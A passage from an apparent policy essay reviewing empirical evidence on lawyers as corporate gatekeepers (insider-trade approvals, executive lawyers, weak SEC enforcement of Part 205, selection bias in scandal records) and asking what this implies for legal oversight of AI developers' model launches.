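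The later improvements are hard to interpret. Fewer restatements could mean that companies made fewer mistakes or that their lawyers were good at resisting corrections. Cautionary language informs investors, but it also protects the company in court. Companies also choose when to involve lawyers. The comparison makes lawyers look worse than they are if companies involve them mainly for awkward questions, and better than they are if careful companies are more willing to pay for them.

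The finding about commercially valuable information is discouraging in the case of AI developers, because details of how a model fails a safety test are often trade secrets too, and lawyers would probably resist disclosing them.

*Lawyers: Gatekeepers of the Sovereign Debt Market?* tests whether outside law firms reassure investors by vouching for governments that borrow money. It finds that hiring an outside firm sent the market a negative signal about the coming bond issue, probably because governments bring in outside lawyers when a deal is difficult. Similarly, an AI developer that hires an expensive firm to review a particular launch may be unusually worried about it.

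In *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*, a review of the research, Kim concludes from this limited evidence that outside lawyers may be less likely than in-house ones to press a client to obey the law. Outside lawyers tend to assess risk neutrally, like the lawyer in the earlier example who reports "some regulatory exposure" and leaves the decision to the client. Kim still thinks their work on disclosure may benefit investors overall.

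### In-house lawyers

Studies of in-house lawyers have clearer numbers, but they are only indirect evidence about law firms, because a general counsel knows the company better and has more to lose by annoying the chief executive.

*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) examines trades by executives and directors in their own company's shares. Companies usually restrict these trades around events such as earnings announcements, when insiders know things that investors don't. The restricted periods lasted 48 days on average, but about 24% of all insider trades took place during them. About 80% of the companies also required the general counsel to approve each trade. An early draft used the policies of 260 companies, according to the Law Department Management Blog post *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance,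 specifically insider trading*.

The table gives the insiders' average daily returns, adjusted for risk.

| | No approval required | General counsel must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trades | 0.03% | −0.01% |
| Trades in restricted periods | 0.06% | −0.01% |

Over the 180 days after a trade, the gap in the second row adds up to 12.6%, or $126,000 on a $1 million trade. Only the trades without approval predicted surprises in the company's later earnings, which suggests those insiders were using secret information.

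The approval requirement probably caused much of the difference in insiders' profits. Jagolinzer and his colleagues found that companies requiring approval had more secrets to exploit than other companies did, and the difference in profits remained when they compared companies with similar opportunities for insiders. Insiders at the companies that required approval also had not made smaller profits in earlier years.

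This is the most convincing of these studies, partly because it looks at a specific decision that a lawyer could refuse to approve. It also suggests that a written restriction does little unless somebody has to approve the exceptions. An AI developer's safety framework might have the same weakness if executives can decide for themselves when a test is unnecessary.

But refusing an insider's trade is much easier than refusing a launch. The law on insider trading is fairly clear, and a refusal costs the executive money but the company almost nothing. The general counsel is protecting the client from one of its own managers. Objecting to a profitable launch may cost the client itself hundreds of millions of dollars.

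In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) studied a broader range of misconduct. By then 44% of companies had a lawyer among their executives. The researchers compared how companies changed after hiring one with how other companies changed over the same period. Hiring a lawyer as an executive was associated with 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer monitoring breaches. In a separate analysis, lawyers explained about half as much of the variation in companies' compliance, monitoring and business development as chief executives did.

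The timing of hires can exaggerate a result like this 50% fall. Suppose 1,000 identical companies each have a 10% chance of a breach in any year. About 100 will have one this year. If all of those hire an executive lawyer in response, only about 10 of them will have a breach next year, a fall of 90%, even if the lawyers have no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by looking at several years before each hire, but they can't easily rule out that a company hired the lawyer as part of a wider clean-up.

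Counting breaches is also a problem because most enter the data only after somebody detects or punishes them. *An Integrated Analysis of the Corporate General Counsel's Impact on Accounting Choices*, a thesis from the University of Maryland, links general counsel to milder penalties when a company's improper accounting comes to light. In some data, a lawyer who is good at defending misconduct could therefore look like one who prevents it. The same thesis finds that companies with a general counsel in top management later spent less on research, equipment and buildings, and had less volatile share prices. The lawyers may have restrained these companies, or cautious companies may be more likely to promote their lawyers.

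Morse and colleagues note that executive lawyers face growing pressure to spend time on business strategy. Pay may also affect these lawyers' judgment, particularly if it includes shares that rise with the company's profits. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) found more aggressive accounting at companies that paid their general counsel highly. High pay may make lawyers more accommodating, or companies with aggressive accounting may have to pay more because the job is riskier.

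*Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities class action lawsuits?* (2024) calls the earlier evidence mixed, although it cites studies that found more credible forecasts and fewer share price crashes at companies with a lawyer in top management. Some evidence also suggests that companies commit fewer regulatory violations when the chief legal officer doubles as corporate secretary, a job that involves close work with the board. That effect appears mainly at companies with many independent directors, so a lawyer's access to the board may help only if the directors are willing to act.

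Kim reads the evidence as showing that general counsel usually police serious illegality but tolerate much aggressive conduct. This reading seems fair, and it is bad news for AI safety in the United States, where a reckless release may be aggressive but legal. Kim thinks lawyers who sit on the board may be a more promising check than in-house or outside counsel, but that suggestion rests on a single study.

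### Part 205's enforcement record

In March 2022, more than 18 years after Part 205's reporting-up duties took effect, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said the agency had "never brought a single case" finding a violation of the rule (Lee, 2022, *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*). A later essay, The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset*, says the same. No case seems to have become public since.

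Perfect compliance is an implausible explanation. The rule covers the lawyers of about 11,484 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate* (2025). If that number had been constant, the rule's first 22 years would have covered about 250,000 company-years. Even if lawyers had provably broken the rule in only one in 10,000 of those, the SEC would have had about 25 cases to bring.

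Lee quotes two law professors, John Coffee and Marc Steinberg, who blame the SEC. Coffee pointed out that after the rule took effect, scandals over backdated stock options and mutual fund trading came to light in which lawyers clearly knew about executives' misconduct. The SEC sued the former general counsels of four companies, including Apple, over backdated options, but it accused them of taking part in the schemes. It has not been willing to punish lawyers who merely fail to report a fraud.

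State authorities haven't filled the gap. In 2003 Susan Koniak wrote that neither she nor her colleagues knew of any state disciplining a lawyer at a major firm for helping with a client's securities fraud.

Privilege is part of the reason. To prove a violation, the SEC would usually have to show what the lawyer knew and told the client, and the client can refuse to disclose this. In *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, Halper, Hogan and Magid (2022) shared the usual worry about candour. They added that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether information is important enough to disclose, and that existing rules already cover most of the bad conduct.

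The SEC may also be reluctant to enforce rules like this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports personally. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found in *Unflexed Muscle* that the SEC has shown little zeal for enforcing that requirement either. Privilege can't fully explain the weak enforcement of this requirement, because the certifications are public.

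Lee also found that lawyers can give executives legal cover. She had several times seen lawyers give disclosure advice she considered reckless, which then protected the executives who followed it. Some defendants argue only that lawyers were present and didn't object, which lets them suggest that the lawyers approved while keeping the conversation secret. A New York judge stopped a defence lawyer from trying this in one trial, but other courts have been more lenient. The same argument could appeal to an AI executive who had invited outside lawyers to a meeting about a launch.

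Scholars disagree about the remedy. According to The Regulatory Review, Carliss Chatman thinks the rule is badly designed because it depends on lawyers' own judgment and encourages them to avoid learning about fraud. Robert Brown and Eli Wald suggest that lawyers may need an oversight body like the one that inspects auditors.

Part 205 has added almost nothing to the expected penalty for staying silent. It may still help lawyers who already want to report, since they can tell an executive that they have no choice. Lee knew of some who had reported up, which sometimes prompted internal investigations. But only about 346 companies, or 3% of those covered, have set up a qualified legal compliance committee to handle such reports.

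Investors seemed to expect the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to matter. Aggarwal (2025), in *In-House Lawyers and the Impact of Crisis-Driven Financial Legislation*, found that around key dates in its passage, shares did unusually well at companies whose general counsel had been there longer. Those lawyers also got larger pay rises soon afterwards. They may have been more valuable because they knew the company well enough to catch problems early. Aggarwal also considers the possibility that they were loyal enough to ignore misconduct and spare the company investigations and lawsuits.

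### The selection problem

Confidentiality hides lawyers' successes more often than their failures, so the public record is skewed toward failures. Vinson & Elkins's work on Enron's deals became public because Enron collapsed. If the firm had talked another client out of a similar deal in 1999, hardly anyone would know.

Suppose law firms advise on 200 dangerous plans, and one in ten of the plans that go ahead ends in a public inquiry, while one in a hundred of those that lawyers stop becomes known.

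| | Lawyers stop 60% | Lawyers stop 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans stopped | 120 | 20 |
| Plans that go ahead | 80 | 180 |
| Failures the public hears about | 8 | 18 |
| Successes the public hears about | About 1 | Probably none |

In the first column, lawyers stop most of the plans, but eight of the nine cases that become public are failures. The second column has more failures, but outsiders don't know that there were 200 plans, so they can't tell whether 18 is a lot. A collection of scandals is therefore very poor evidence of how often lawyers fail, though it is good evidence of how they fail.

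This applies to many of the cases discussed earlier, and probably to the AI industry too. OpenAI's lawyers may have argued for halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, opposed the halt, or never been asked. If they argued for it, this would be a success that outsiders can't count.

Undercover tests avoid some of the problem, because the investigator sees refusals as well as agreements. Lee mentions one that was broadcast on television in 2016, in which the campaign group Global Witness sent a man to New York law firms posing as an adviser to a foreign minister who wanted to move suspicious money into American property. Only one of the 16 lawyers he met turned him down on the spot. None had taken him on as a client, and some might have refused after further checks, so the test is better evidence that lawyers will discuss such work than that they will do it. It is also weak evidence of how firms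 treat an established client that makes AI models.

Routine inspections would provide better evidence. Inspectors of American auditors review a selection of audits each year, including many with no known problems. A body like the one Brown and Wald suggest could do the same with legal files and find out how often lawyers object and what happens next. It would first need a way to read the files without destroying the client's privilege, and that difficulty is a large part of why no such body exists.

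### What carries over to AI safety

The insider trading result probably carries over best, but only to narrow questions with clear answers. A developer could require a lawyer to confirm in writing, before each launch, that staff have finished every test promised in its safety framework. Both this request and an insider's request to trade are specific enough to check against a rule. The study is not evidence that lawyers would be equally good at deciding whether those tests were adequate.

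Securities lawyers also get much more feedback than AI lawyers. They have decades of court decisions to learn from, and the SEC regularly tells companies which disclosures it finds inadequate. A lawyer who advises on a model's ability to help with viruses may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good. The lawyer also depends on the developer's scientists to explain what the tests mean. Lawyers who are unsure of the science may defer to the client more than the lawyers in the studies did, although a few might become more cautious.

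The disclosure results suggest that lawyers could make a developer's risk reports clearer and more cautious. Better reports would help regulators and outside researchers but might not make the model itself safer.

Direct evidence that lawyers prevent AI disasters will be very hard to get. Suppose good legal advice cuts a developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. A study would need about 1,100 years of data from developers with good advice, and as many from developers without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five developers in each group, collecting that much data would take more than 200 years.

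Researchers would do better to study more common events, for example by measuring how often launch plans change after lawyers comment on them. They could start with interviews. Schwarcz and colleagues persuaded breach lawyers to describe their own unflattering habits, and lawyers who advise AI developers might be equally frank if they and their clients stayed anonymous.

A developer could also record every legal question about a launch, the firm's answer, and whether the plan changed, all before anyone knows how the launch will turn out. An outside evaluator such as METR could check the record and publish yearly totals. A report that lawyers had objected to 6 of 40 launches, and that the company had changed 4 of those, would reveal very little privileged advice. The developer could make itself look good by asking about trivial matters and changing its plans when the lawyers objected, so the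 evaluator would have to read the questions as well as count them.
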